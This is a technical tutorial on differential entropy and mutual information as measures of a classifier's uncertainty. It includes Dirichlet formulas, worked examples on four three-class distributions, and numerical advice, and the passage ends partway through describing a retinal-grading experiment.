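# Differential entropy and mutual information as measures of uncertainty over class predictions

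## Distributions over class predictions and what the two measures ask of them

Differential entropy and mutual information measure how uncertain a classifier is about an input. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, for example by labelling a photograph "cat", "dog" or "horse", and usually outputs one probability per class. Both measures instead need a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, and each reduces the spread of that distribution to a single number. Researchers use them to flag likely errors, detect inputs unlike the training data, and choose which examples are worth labelling.

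A single list of class probabilities cannot show why a classifier is uncertain. Suppose a classifier gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. The same probabilities would suit a coin that has proved fair over ten thousand flips and a bent coin that nobody has ever flipped. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) describe the equivalent for a trained model in their survey, *Prior and Posterior Networks*. The training data form two overlapping clusters, and the model gives a new point a uniform prediction. The point may lie in the overlap, where even a perfect model could do no better, or the model may have no basis for choosing.

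Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and more training examples do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, including its unfamiliarity with an input, and more data can reduce it. Whether the two can be separated cleanly in practice is disputed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that a single list of probabilities expresses only aleatoric uncertainty, because the predictor uses one hypothesis, which gives one distribution.

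Retraining a classifier reveals some of the uncertainty in its predictions. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, trained 100 classifiers on the same ten-class image task from different random starting points and recorded the probability each gave to the true class. The probabilities varied widely for a difficult picture of an automobile, but only a little for an easier picture of a deer. Training only one classifier would have given a single probability for each picture, without showing how much retraining might change it.

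### The simplex and the Dirichlet distribution

A class-probability vector, written μ, is a list of K probabilities, one per class, that sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the simplex, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty in one class, the centre is the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and every point on an edge gives at least one class zero probability. For each input, an ordinary classifier outputs one point on the simplex, while an ensemble, which is a set of several models, outputs one point per model.

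A probability distribution over the points of the simplex is a second-order distribution: a distribution over distributions. The cloud from an ensemble is one example, with equal weight on each point. The other common choice is a smooth density, nearly always a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive concentration parameter α_c for each class. Its density at μ is

Dir(μ | α) = Γ(α0) / [Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K)] × μ₁^(α₁ − 1) ⋯ μ_K^(α_K − 1),

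where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers, and α0 is the sum of the concentration parameters. The fraction in front only makes the total probability one. The powers of μ determine the shape.

The mean of the Dirichlet gives class c the probability α_c/α0, where α0 is the sum of the α_c and is called the precision. This mean is the model's output when a single prediction is needed. If a class has mean probability m, the variance of its probability is m(1 − m)/(α0 + 1), so for a given mean, a larger precision makes the distribution sharper.

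The parameters can be read in terms of label counts. If we start from the flat Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1, 1), which gives all class-probability vectors equal density, Bayes' rule adds one to α_c for each observation of class c. After 99 observations, all of class 1, the parameters are (100, 1, 1). After 33 observations of each class, they are (34, 34, 34). The precision is 102 in both cases because the amount of evidence is the same, but in the second case the evidence favors equal probabilities for the three classes.

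Ordinary training does not determine the precision, α0. If a network sets each α_c to the exponential of its raw score for class c, the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output of a standard classifier. Adding the same constant to every raw score multiplies every α_c by the same factor, which changes α0 but not the mean. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the mean. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, concluded that a network needs a different loss for its precision to be informative.

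### Three cases and four example distributions

Malinin and Gales describe how a second-order distribution should look in three situations. For a familiar, clear input, the density should be sharp and sit in one corner of the simplex. For an input from a region where classes overlap, the density should also be sharp but sit in the centre, because the training data support predicting equal class probabilities. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those in the training data, the density should spread evenly over the whole simplex.

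Total uncertainty, the usual summary of a prediction, cannot distinguish the ambiguous input from the unfamiliar one. It is the Shannon entropy of the average class-probability vector, and it is highest when that average is uniform. Because it depends only on the mean, it is the same for (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1), whose densities have the same mean but different shapes.

Malinin and Gales showed the consequence on synthetic data with three classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points, using a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units. When the clouds were separate, total uncertainty and differential entropy were both low where there was data and high elsewhere. When the clouds were four times as wide and overlapped, total uncertainty was high both in the overlap and far from all the data, while differential entropy stayed low over the whole region of training data and rose outside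 it. The training objective had rewarded the network for flat Dirichlets on inputs outside that region, so the experiment shows that differential entropy can distinguish class overlap from distance to the data once a network encodes the difference.

Four Dirichlet distributions on three classes will serve as worked examples throughout. The last two columns of the table follow directly from the parameters.

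| Example | Parameters | Precision α0 | Mean | Standard deviation of μ₁ | Draws in which one class exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | (100, 1, 1) | 102 | (0.980, 0.010, 0.010) | 0.014 | over 99.9% |
| Ambiguous | (34, 34, 34) | 102 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.046 | almost none |
| Flat | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.236 | 3% |
| Sparse | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.413 | about 66% |

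The confident Dirichlet has a sharp peak at the first corner. The ambiguous one has a narrow peak at the centre, so nearly every vector drawn from it is close to an even three-way split. Draws from the flat one are equally likely to land anywhere.

The sparse Dirichlet, which is less intuitive, has every parameter below 1. The powers in its formula are therefore negative, so the density grows without limit towards the edges and corners of the simplex and is lowest in the middle. Two in three draws give one class a probability above 0.9, and each class is equally likely to be that class. The distribution represents near certainty that the answer is clear-cut, but gives no indication of which answer it is. Ulmer and colleagues describe a proposal by Nandy and colleagues (2020) to train networks to produce this kind of shape for unfamiliar inputs, with the density pushed out to the edges of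 the simplex, because a flat density is too easy to mistake for one that is merely spread out.

The ambiguous, flat and sparse examples have the same mean and therefore the same total uncertainty. To tell them apart, we have to look at the distributions themselves.

Differential entropy measures how flat the density is. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet and falls when the probability concentrates anywhere, whether in one corner, in the centre or in all the corners at once.

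Mutual information measures how far apart the predictions are. It is total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If ten networks all output (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction is as uncertain as each individual one, so the mutual information is zero. If five of the networks instead output (1, 0) and the other five output (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but no individual network is uncertain, so disagreement accounts for all of the total uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues also interpret mutual information as the amount one would expect to learn about μ from being told the true label.

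The two questions have different answers for the sparse Dirichlet. Its draws lie very far apart, yet its density is nowhere near flat.

### Where the distributions come from

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce only a sample of points from an implicit second-order distribution. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the user keeps it on at prediction time and runs the same input many times, with a different random selection each time.

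Other networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet in one pass:

- Prior networks, the proposal of Malinin and Gales, learn from two sets of data. The loss pulls the output towards a sharp Dirichlet at the correct corner for ordinary training examples, and towards the flat Dirichlet for a supply of OOD examples.
- Evidential networks, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class and usually set α_c to that evidence plus 1. No evidence gives the flat Dirichlet. A network with this offset can never produce the sparse one.
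- Posterior networks, from Charpentier and colleagues' *Posterior Network* (2020), estimate how densely the training examples of each class lie around the input and treat the result as a count of observations. They need no OOD examples.
- Distilled ensembles start from a finished ensemble. The method dates from *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019); as Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, describe it, a single model learns by maximum likelihood to output a Dirichlet that fits the members' predictions.

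One can also fit a Dirichlet to an ensemble without training another network. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki do this by matching the mean and variance of the members' probabilities for each class. They prefer it to evidential training, which they describe as highly sensitive to the choice of loss, regularisation and activation function.

The source of the distribution limits which measure can be computed. Mutual information needs only points, so it works for every method above, but differential entropy needs a density. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026) compared methods for sorting the spectra of stars and galaxies into ten or more classes. They tried to estimate differential entropy from samples, using kernel density estimation among other techniques, but found no satisfactory way to do it. They could compute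 it only for their Dirichlet model, which has a formula for it. However, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that the real predictive distributions of deep networks rarely have the shape of a Dirichlet.

None of these methods guarantees the three ideal shapes. Ulmer and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout passes and one evidential network on the Iris data, which has measurements of flowers from three species. For a flower in the overlap between two species, the evidential network put its density between those two corners, and most of the ensemble and dropout predictions landed there too. For a point far from all the data, the evidential network gave an almost uniform density, while the ensemble and dropout predictions still leaned towards two of the species. This result favours the evidential network, but it comes from a handful of test points in a very small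 problem. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that ordinary training does not push Dirichlet networks towards the ideal behaviour.

### How the two measures arose

Mutual information came into this field through active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. One approach is to pick the input whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, θ. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) trace this idea to Lindley (1956) and MacKay (1992) in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Computing this reduction directly is hard because the model may have thousands of parameters, or infinitely many in the Gaussian process models that Houlsby and colleagues used, and it would have to be updated for every possible label of every candidate input.

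Houlsby and colleagues avoided this problem by using the symmetry of mutual information. The information that the label provides about the parameters equals the information that the parameters provide about the label, and the second quantity involves only entropies over the classes. The best input to label is then one where the average prediction is uncertain but each setting of the parameters produces a confident prediction. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Selecting inputs by total uncertainty alone can go wrong because the learner may keep requesting labels for inputs close to a decision boundary, where the labels are noisy and teach it little.

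Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, applied the measure to dropout networks. In 2017 Depeweg and co-workers gave the parts their now familiar names, first in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*. In a later paper, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues call the average entropy aleatoric and the remainder, the mutual information, epistemic. In one test they drew 750 training points, dense in three places and thin in between, from a curve whose noise varied along its length. The epistemic part was high where the data were thin, while total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They were predicting a continuous quantity, so the "differential entropy" in their paper is that of the predicted value, not that of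 a Dirichlet.

Malinin and Gales proposed differential entropy as a measure for prior networks. They also distinguished two forms of mutual information. For an ensemble, the relevant form is between the label and the parameters θ, because the predictions differ only through the parameters that produced them. A single Dirichlet network has one fixed set of parameters, so the spread in predictions comes from the Dirichlet it outputs, and the relevant form is between the label and the class-probability vector μ.

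The calculation is the same in both cases, and for an ensemble of ordinary classifiers the two forms give the same number, since each member's parameters fix its μ. The disagreement has a different source in each case. Ensemble members disagree because the training data allowed several different models. In a single Dirichlet network, the disagreement depends on what the network was trained to output by its loss function, and Malinin and Gales call it distributional uncertainty. An ensemble of Dirichlet networks has both sources of spread, so anyone who reports a mutual information for such a system needs to state which form it is.

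## Computing differential entropy: how flat the Dirichlet is

The differential entropy of a second-order distribution is minus the average logarithm of its density, averaged over class-probability vectors drawn from that distribution. Draws from a sharp density mostly land where the density is high, which makes the average logarithm large and the entropy low. For a Dirichlet the average has an exact formula, so a network that outputs concentration parameters needs no sampling:

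h(α) = Σ ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α0) − Σ (α_c − 1) [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0)].

Both sums run over the K classes. For a whole number n, Γ(n) is (n − 1)!, so Γ(4) is 6. The digamma function, ψ, is the slope of ln Γ. ψ(x) is close to ln x when x is large, and the identity ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x is enough to work some cases by hand. Malinin and Gales quote the formula as a standard result. It also appears in later work on evidential networks, including *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) and *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024).

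### Where the formula comes from

Let B(α) stand for Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K) / Γ(α0), the inverse of the fraction in front of the Dirichlet density. The logarithm of the density at μ is then

−ln B(α) + Σ (α_c − 1) ln μ_c.

Only the ln μ_c terms vary from draw to draw, so the one missing ingredient is the average of ln μ_c.

That average follows from the fact that the density integrates to one, which means that B(α) equals the integral of μ₁^(α₁ − 1) ⋯ μ_K^(α_K − 1) over the simplex. Differentiate both sides with respect to α_c. Inside the integral, this brings down a factor of ln μ_c. Dividing by B(α) turns the integral into an average over the Dirichlet, and turns the other side into the slope of ln B(α):

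E[ln μ_c] = ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0).

Ulmer and colleagues derive the same result from the general theory of exponential families. For the flat Dirichlet on three classes, the average log probability of each class is ψ(1) − ψ(3) = −(1 + 1/2) = −1.5. Substituting the general expression for this average into the expected log density and reversing the sign gives the formula for h(α).

### The four values

The confident example, (100, 1, 1), needs no software. Its precision is 102.

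1. Γ(1) is 1, so the second and third classes add nothing to the first sum, which is ln Γ(100).
2. Γ(102) is 101 × 100 × Γ(100). Subtracting ln Γ(102) therefore leaves −ln(10,100), or −9.220.
3. In the last sum, the second and third classes have α_c − 1 = 0 and drop out again.
4. For the first class, ψ(100) − ψ(102) is −(1/100 + 1/101), or −0.0199. Multiplying by 99 gives −1.970.
5. The differential entropy is −9.220 − (−1.970) = −7.25 nats.

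The other examples follow the same steps. The table splits each value into ln B(α), which combines the first two terms of the formula, and the contribution of the last sum.

| Example | Parameters | ln B(α) | Contribution of the last sum | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | (100, 1, 1) | −9.22 | +1.97 | −7.25 |
| Ambiguous | (34, 34, 34) | −113.19 | +109.74 | −3.45 |
| Flat | (1, 1, 1) | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
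| Sparse | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | +5.66 | −18.69 | −13.02 |

(The entries are rounded separately, so the sparse row appears to be off by 0.01.)

These values are a good test for new code. The ambiguous row is the hardest test, because two numbers above 100 nearly cancel. For the sparse row, the inputs are ln Γ(0.1) = 2.253, ln Γ(0.3) = 1.096, ψ(0.1) = −10.424 and ψ(0.3) = −3.503.

The sparse Dirichlet has by far the lowest differential entropy, even though its draws are widely scattered, because most of them land where the density is very high. Its average log density of 13.02 corresponds to a density of about 450,000, compared with 2 for the flat Dirichlet.

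### Why the values are negative

Differential entropy can be negative, unlike the Shannon entropy of a list of probabilities, because a density can exceed one and a probability cannot. On a region with area less than one, a density must exceed one somewhere. For three classes, with μ₁ and μ₂ as coordinates (μ₃ = 1 − μ₁ − μ₂), the simplex is a right triangle of area 1/2. A flat density on it must equal 2 everywhere to integrate to one, so its differential entropy is −ln 2, or about −0.69. A negative value therefore doesn't indicate a bug, and zero has no special meaning as a threshold.

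Some authors avoid negative entropies by dividing the simplex into bins. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), a study of two-class problems, uses 1,000 bins and reports the Shannon entropy over them in bits. A distribution concentrated in one bin has an entropy of zero, and the uniform distribution has an entropy of about 9.97. Subtracting log₂(1,000) from the binned entropy and multiplying by ln 2 gives the differential entropy in nats, so one of the study's entries, 4.869 bits, becomes about −3.53 nats. The conversion works only when the bins are narrow compared with the width of the density.

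### The KL divergence to the flat Dirichlet

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a density p to a density q is the average of ln(p/q) over draws from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Here p is the Dirichlet in question and q is the flat one, whose density is Γ(K) at every point of the simplex. Because ln q is a constant, the average splits at once:

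KL = E[ln p] − ln Γ(K) = −h(α) − ln Γ(K),

and therefore

h(α) = −ln Γ(K) − KL.

The flat Dirichlet has the highest differential entropy of any density on the simplex. Its entropy is −ln Γ(K), where K is the number of classes. Every other density has a positive divergence from the flat one, which lowers its entropy below this maximum.

The divergence is 6.56 for the confident example, 2.76 for the ambiguous one, 0 for the flat one and 12.33 for the sparse one. A density spread evenly over a fraction f of the simplex has a divergence of −ln f, so the ambiguous example is as concentrated as a density spread evenly over 6.3% of the simplex. The equivalent fraction is 0.14% for the confident example and about 0.0004% for the sparse one.

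*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) shows a matching identity for Shannon entropy: the entropy of a distribution over m outcomes is ln m minus its divergence from the uniform distribution. A variable that ranges over the whole real line has no such identity because no uniform distribution exists there, whereas the simplex has a uniform distribution because it is bounded.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* interprets the divergence from the flat Dirichlet as the penalty a learner accepts for concentrating its belief, so a larger accepted penalty means greater certainty. Several training methods include this penalty explicitly in their loss. Posterior networks subtract the differential entropy, while evidential networks remove the evidence for the correct class and then add the divergence from the flat Dirichlet. For the same parameters,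 the two penalties differ only by the constant ln Γ(K), so they have the same gradient.

Anyone using a published formula for the divergence should first test it on the flat Dirichlet, where the result must be zero. The general formula in Malinin and Gales passes this test. The special case printed by Ulmer and colleagues has the wrong sign on ln Γ(K), so for three classes it gives 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The error adds a constant, which doesn't affect training but shifts every reported score.

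### Why the value depends on the coordinates

Differential entropy depends on how one measures area on the simplex, but some changes of measure keep the inputs in the same order. For example, drawing the simplex as an equilateral triangle in three-dimensional space, instead of using μ₁ and μ₂ as coordinates, multiplies every area by √3 and so adds 0.55 to every entropy value.

Other changes of variables stretch some regions more than others. A natural choice for neural networks is the pair of log-ratios ln(μ₁/μ₃) and ln(μ₂/μ₃), which are differences between a classifier's raw scores. *Kernel Topic Models* (2011) follows MacKay (1998) in using softmax coordinates of this kind, because a Gaussian fits a Dirichlet much better in them than on the simplex. *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models* (2021) gives another derivation of the change of variables, and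 *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) applies it to classifiers.

Moving to log-ratios multiplies the density at each point by μ₁μ₂μ₃, so the exponent of each μ_c rises from α_c − 1 to α_c. The corners of the triangle move to infinity. The flat Dirichlet becomes a hump peaked at the centre, and the sparse one becomes a very broad hump. The new entropy is h(α) − Σ E[ln μ_c], which for the flat example is −0.69 + 4.5 = 3.81.

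| Example | Differential entropy, probabilities | Differential entropy, log-ratios | KL divergence to the flat Dirichlet, either coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | −7.25 | 3.16 | 6.56 |
| Ambiguous | −3.45 | −0.13 | 2.76 |
| Flat | −0.69 | 3.81 | 0 |
| Sparse | −13.02 | 7.74 | 12.33 |

The change of coordinates moves the sparse example from the lowest entropy to the highest, and the confident and ambiguous examples swap places. The KL divergence stays the same because both densities are multiplied by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in their ratio. Chodrow prefers the divergence as a starting point for information theory because it cannot be negative and does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

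For a fixed number of classes, the divergence ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of the usual differential entropy. It is clearer to report, since zero means flat and larger values mean more concentrated. It still depends on the choice to treat the distribution with equal density in μ as complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) proposed this requirement as an axiom for uncertainty measures, but *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) treats it as a modelling choice that need not apply to every measure.

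### What happens when the parameters are large

When every α_c is large, the Dirichlet is close to a Gaussian, and a simpler formula shows what drives the differential entropy. Let m_c be the mean probability of class c. The variance of μ_c is m_c(1 − m_c)/(α0 + 1), and the covariance of μ_c and μ_d is −m_c m_d/(α0 + 1). For the first K − 1 probabilities, the determinant of the covariance matrix works out to the product of all K means divided by (α0 + 1)^(K − 1). The entropy of a Gaussian in K − 1 dimensions is half the logarithm of (2πe)^(K − 1) times that determinant. Replacing α0 + 1 with α0, which hardly matters at this size, gives

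h(α) ≈ (K − 1)/2 × ln(2πe/α0) + ½ Σ ln m_c.

For the ambiguous example, the approximation gives −3.435, against an exact value of −3.452. For the confident example, it gives −6.42 instead of −7.25, because two of the parameters are only 1. The approximation is accurate only when every parameter is large, so a high precision is not enough.

The first term depends only on the amount of evidence. With three classes, every doubling of the precision lowers the entropy by ln 2, or 0.69. The second term depends only on the mean. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, and it falls without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. At a fixed precision, moving the mean from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) lowers the entropy by 0.77, and moving it from there to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) lowers it by another 2.20.

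Differential entropy therefore depends on both confidence in a class and sharpness of belief. The confident and ambiguous examples have 99 observations each, but their values differ by 3.80. A Dirichlet centred on equal probabilities would need a precision of about 4,600, instead of 102, to reach the confident example's −7.25. An input with fewer observations can even have the lower differential entropy. Starting from the flat Dirichlet, 13 observations of a single class give (14, 1, 1), whose differential entropy is −3.55. The ambiguous example has more than seven times as many observations, but its value is higher, at −3.45. Malinin and Gales acknowledge the effect in passing, writing that the measure "also captures elements of data uncertainty".

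The Dirichlet family causes this. Differential entropy stays the same when a density shifts across the simplex without changing shape, so it satisfies another of the axioms that *Subjective Risk Decomposition* examines. But a Dirichlet cannot shift without changing shape. At a fixed precision, its spread shrinks as its mean approaches a corner, which lowers its differential entropy. α0 directly measures the amount of evidence, separately from the mean.

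### Why an ensemble needs a fitted density

An ensemble provides a finite set of points on the simplex, and such a set has no density. Suppose we replace each of ten members with a small, non-overlapping square of side 0.01. The density is then uniform over a total area of 0.001, and the differential entropy is ln 0.001, or −6.91. With squares of side 0.001 it is −11.51, and it falls without limit as the squares shrink. Because the result depends only on the size chosen for the squares and not on their positions, ten networks that agree closely have the same differential entropy as ten that disagree widely. Malinin and Gales therefore leave the differential entropy column blank for Monte Carlo dropout in their results.

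Fitting a Dirichlet to the ensemble members' predictions, by distillation or by matching their mean and variance, provides a density whose differential entropy can be computed. If the predictions average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and each class probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance formula gives α0 = (2/9)/0.01 − 1 ≈ 21.2. The fitted Dirichlet has three parameters of about 7.07 and a differential entropy of −1.95.

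The differential entropy describes the fitted Dirichlet, so it describes the ensemble only as well as the Dirichlet fits it. If half the members favour one class and half favour another, a Dirichlet with parameters above 1 has a single peak between the two groups, where no member lies.

### Numerical advice

Code should call a log-gamma function instead of computing Γ and then taking its logarithm. Γ(172) is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number, and Γ(36) is too large for a 32-bit one, so even the ambiguous example would overflow in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use.

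Large parameters also cause cancellation errors. A network with an exponential output reaches a precision of one million with a raw score of about 13.8. At that precision, ln Γ(α0) is roughly 12.8 million, and 32-bit numbers of that size are a whole unit apart, so the result can be wrong by a nat or more. Converting the parameters to 64-bit before computing anything fixes this. When all the parameters are large, the Gaussian approximation also works. With three classes and every α_c above 1,000, its error is below 0.001.

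Very small parameters are harder to deal with, because the formula is correct but its result is hard to use. Near zero, ψ(α_c) behaves like −1/α_c, so the term for a single tiny parameter outweighs all the others. Changing the confident example from (100, 1, 1) to (100, 1, 0.001) lowers its differential entropy from −7.25 to about −1,001, although the prediction has barely changed. A few such inputs can dominate the average over a test set.

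Evidential networks avoid this problem because they add 1 to the evidence. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) notes that posterior networks do the same, while prior networks and distilled ensembles output the parameters directly. With an exponential output, a raw score of −7 gives a parameter below 0.001. A rectified output without an offset can produce a parameter of exactly zero, for which the Dirichlet is undefined.

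Setting a floor under α_c is a sensible precaution, but the floor then determines the extreme values. With a floor of 0.01, the same input scores about −103 instead of −1,001. Anyone who uses a floor should report it with the results and summarise the scores by their median or ranks instead of their mean.

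## Computing mutual information: how much the predictions disagree

To compute mutual information, let m be the average class-probability vector, and let H(μ) = −Σ μ_c ln μ_c be the Shannon entropy of a vector μ, counting 0 ln 0 as zero. Then

mutual information = H(m) − E[H(μ)],

where E is the average over the second-order distribution. For an ensemble, this is the ordinary average over the members. For a Dirichlet, it is an integral with an exact formula.

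Suppose two ensemble members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the mean, is ln 2, or 0.693. Each member's entropy is 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, a little over half of the total. Two members that both output (0.5, 0.5) have the same total uncertainty but a mutual information of zero.

### The average divergence from the mean

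Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. To see this, write the divergence of one prediction as

KL(μ ‖ m) = Σ μ_c ln μ_c − Σ μ_c ln m_c

and average over the predictions. The first sum becomes −E[H(μ)]. In the second, only μ_c varies, and its average is m_c, so the term becomes −Σ m_c ln m_c, which is H(m). In the example, each member's divergence from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368, as before.

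Mutual information is never negative, because KL divergences are never negative. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that for a finite ensemble this average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. Computing the value both ways is an easy check on new code.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* avoids calling this quantity epistemic uncertainty because the formula doesn't refer to learning or the amount of data, so it can't show on its own that more data would reduce the disagreement. The paper also splits the disagreement into a part that comes from the choice of training data and a part that comes from randomness in training, such as the initial weights. Members of a deep ensemble usually train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the second part.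 They may all agree on an input even if a different training set would have changed all their predictions.

### The formula for a Dirichlet

For a Dirichlet, the mean is m_c = α_c/α0, which gives the total uncertainty at once. The average entropy requires the expectation of μ_c ln μ_c, which Malinin and Gales describe as a non-standard result. They derive it from the known average of ln μ_c:

1. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by μ_c raises the exponent of μ_c from α_c − 1 to α_c. Apart from a constant factor, the result is the density of a second Dirichlet, with one more observation of class c.
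2. The constant is m_c, because the integral of μ_c times the original density is the mean of μ_c.
3. The expectation of μ_c ln μ_c is therefore m_c times the average of ln μ_c under the second Dirichlet.
4. That average is ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1), the earlier result with both parameters increased by one.

Hence

E[μ_c ln μ_c] = m_c [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1)],

and the mutual information is

−Σ m_c [ln m_c − ψ(α_c + 1) + ψ(α0 + 1)].

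This is easier to read after replacing ln m_c with ln α_c − ln α0 and collecting the terms for each parameter:

mutual information = Σ m_c g(α_c) − g(α0), where g(a) = ψ(a + 1) − ln a.

The function g(a) is positive, decreasing, and close to 1/(2a) when a is large. Mutual information is the weighted average of g over the classes, minus g at the precision. For the flat Dirichlet, it is g(1) − g(3) = 0.423 − 0.158 = 0.265.

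In the confident example, the first class contributes 0.980 × g(100) = 0.0049, which almost exactly cancels g(102). The other two classes contribute 2 × 0.0098 × g(1) = 0.0083. Nearly all of the mutual information therefore comes from the two classes with no observations.

| Example | Parameters | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | (100, 1, 1) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.0083 |
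| Ambiguous | (34, 34, 34) | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.0097 |
| Flat | (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| Sparse | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.099 | 0.255 | 0.844 |

Disagreement makes up less than 1% of the total uncertainty in the ambiguous case, 24% in the flat case and 77% in the sparse case.

Tiny parameters affect mutual information much less than differential entropy. Changing the confident example from (100, 1, 1) to (100, 1, 0.001) lowers its mutual information from 0.0083 to 0.0042, whereas its differential entropy fell by almost a thousand nats. Large parameters can still cause rounding errors. At a precision of one million, g(α0) is about 0.0000005, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near ψ(α0 + 1), so it is lost to rounding in the subtraction. Code should use 64-bit arithmetic or, for parameters above about 10, the series g(a) ≈ 1/(2a) − 1/(12a²).

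### When the predictions lie close together

A simpler formula holds when the spread is small. Expand the entropy of a prediction around the mean vector m. The linear term averages to zero, because the deviations from the mean do. The second derivative of −μ_c ln μ_c is −1/μ_c, and there are no cross terms between classes, so the average entropy is approximately

E[H(μ)] ≈ H(m) − ½ Σ Var(μ_c)/m_c.

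Subtracting this from H(m) gives

mutual information ≈ ½ Σ Var(μ_c)/m_c.

For the opposed pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class has a variance of 0.16 and a mean of 0.5, so the approximation gives 0.32 against an exact value of 0.368. For a three-class Dirichlet, the approximation equals 1/(α0 + 1) whatever the mean, so it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. It is 0.0097 for both the confident and ambiguous examples, 0.25 for the flat one and 0.77 for the sparse one. The approximation is 17% too high for the confident example because two of the classes have probabilities near zero, and their spread is not small compared with their mean.

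Because of the division by the mean, the same spread gives a higher mutual information near the edge of the simplex. Two members that output (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6) have a mutual information of 0.0242. If both move towards the centre, to (0.35, 0.65) and (0.55, 0.45), the distance between them stays the same but the mutual information falls to 0.0203.

For two classes, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* also gives exact limits on the mutual information. If every predicted probability lies between ε and 1 − ε, it is at least 2 Var(μ₁) and at most Var(μ₁)/[2ε(1 − ε)]. With ε = 0.1, the limits for the opposed pair are 0.32 and 0.89. The upper limit becomes useless as ε approaches zero, so variance is a poor guide to mutual information when some predictions are nearly certain.

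### Attributing the disagreement to single classes

The approximation is a sum over classes, which suggests a way to find out which classes the members disagree about. Toure and Stephens, in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, define the contribution of class c as

C_c = Var(μ_c)/(2m_c).

C_c is meant to register disagreement even about rare classes. The variance alone does not, because it cannot exceed m_c(1 − m_c), which is about 0.01 for a class with a mean probability of 0.01. The upper limit on C_c is (1 − m_c)/2, which approaches one half as m_c goes to zero.

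Mutual information can also be split exactly among the classes, with the share of class c equal to E[μ_c ln(μ_c/m_c)]. Toure and Stephens acknowledge this but prefer C_c, because the exact share also vanishes for rare classes. But if one member in a hundred is certain of class c and the rest give it no probability, the exact share is 0.01 × ln 100 = 0.046, while C_c is 0.495. In such cases C_c gives rare classes extra weight, and one can't read it as a portion of the mutual information.

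In the main test, Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 photographs of retinas and trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease on a four-point scale, where the upper two grades require treatment. The network was Bayesian, meaning its weights followed a probability distribution, and 30 random draws of the weights gave 30 predictions per image. The images with the most uncertain predictions went to a human. Among the remaining images, the researchers counted how many patients who needed treatment the network had graded as safe.

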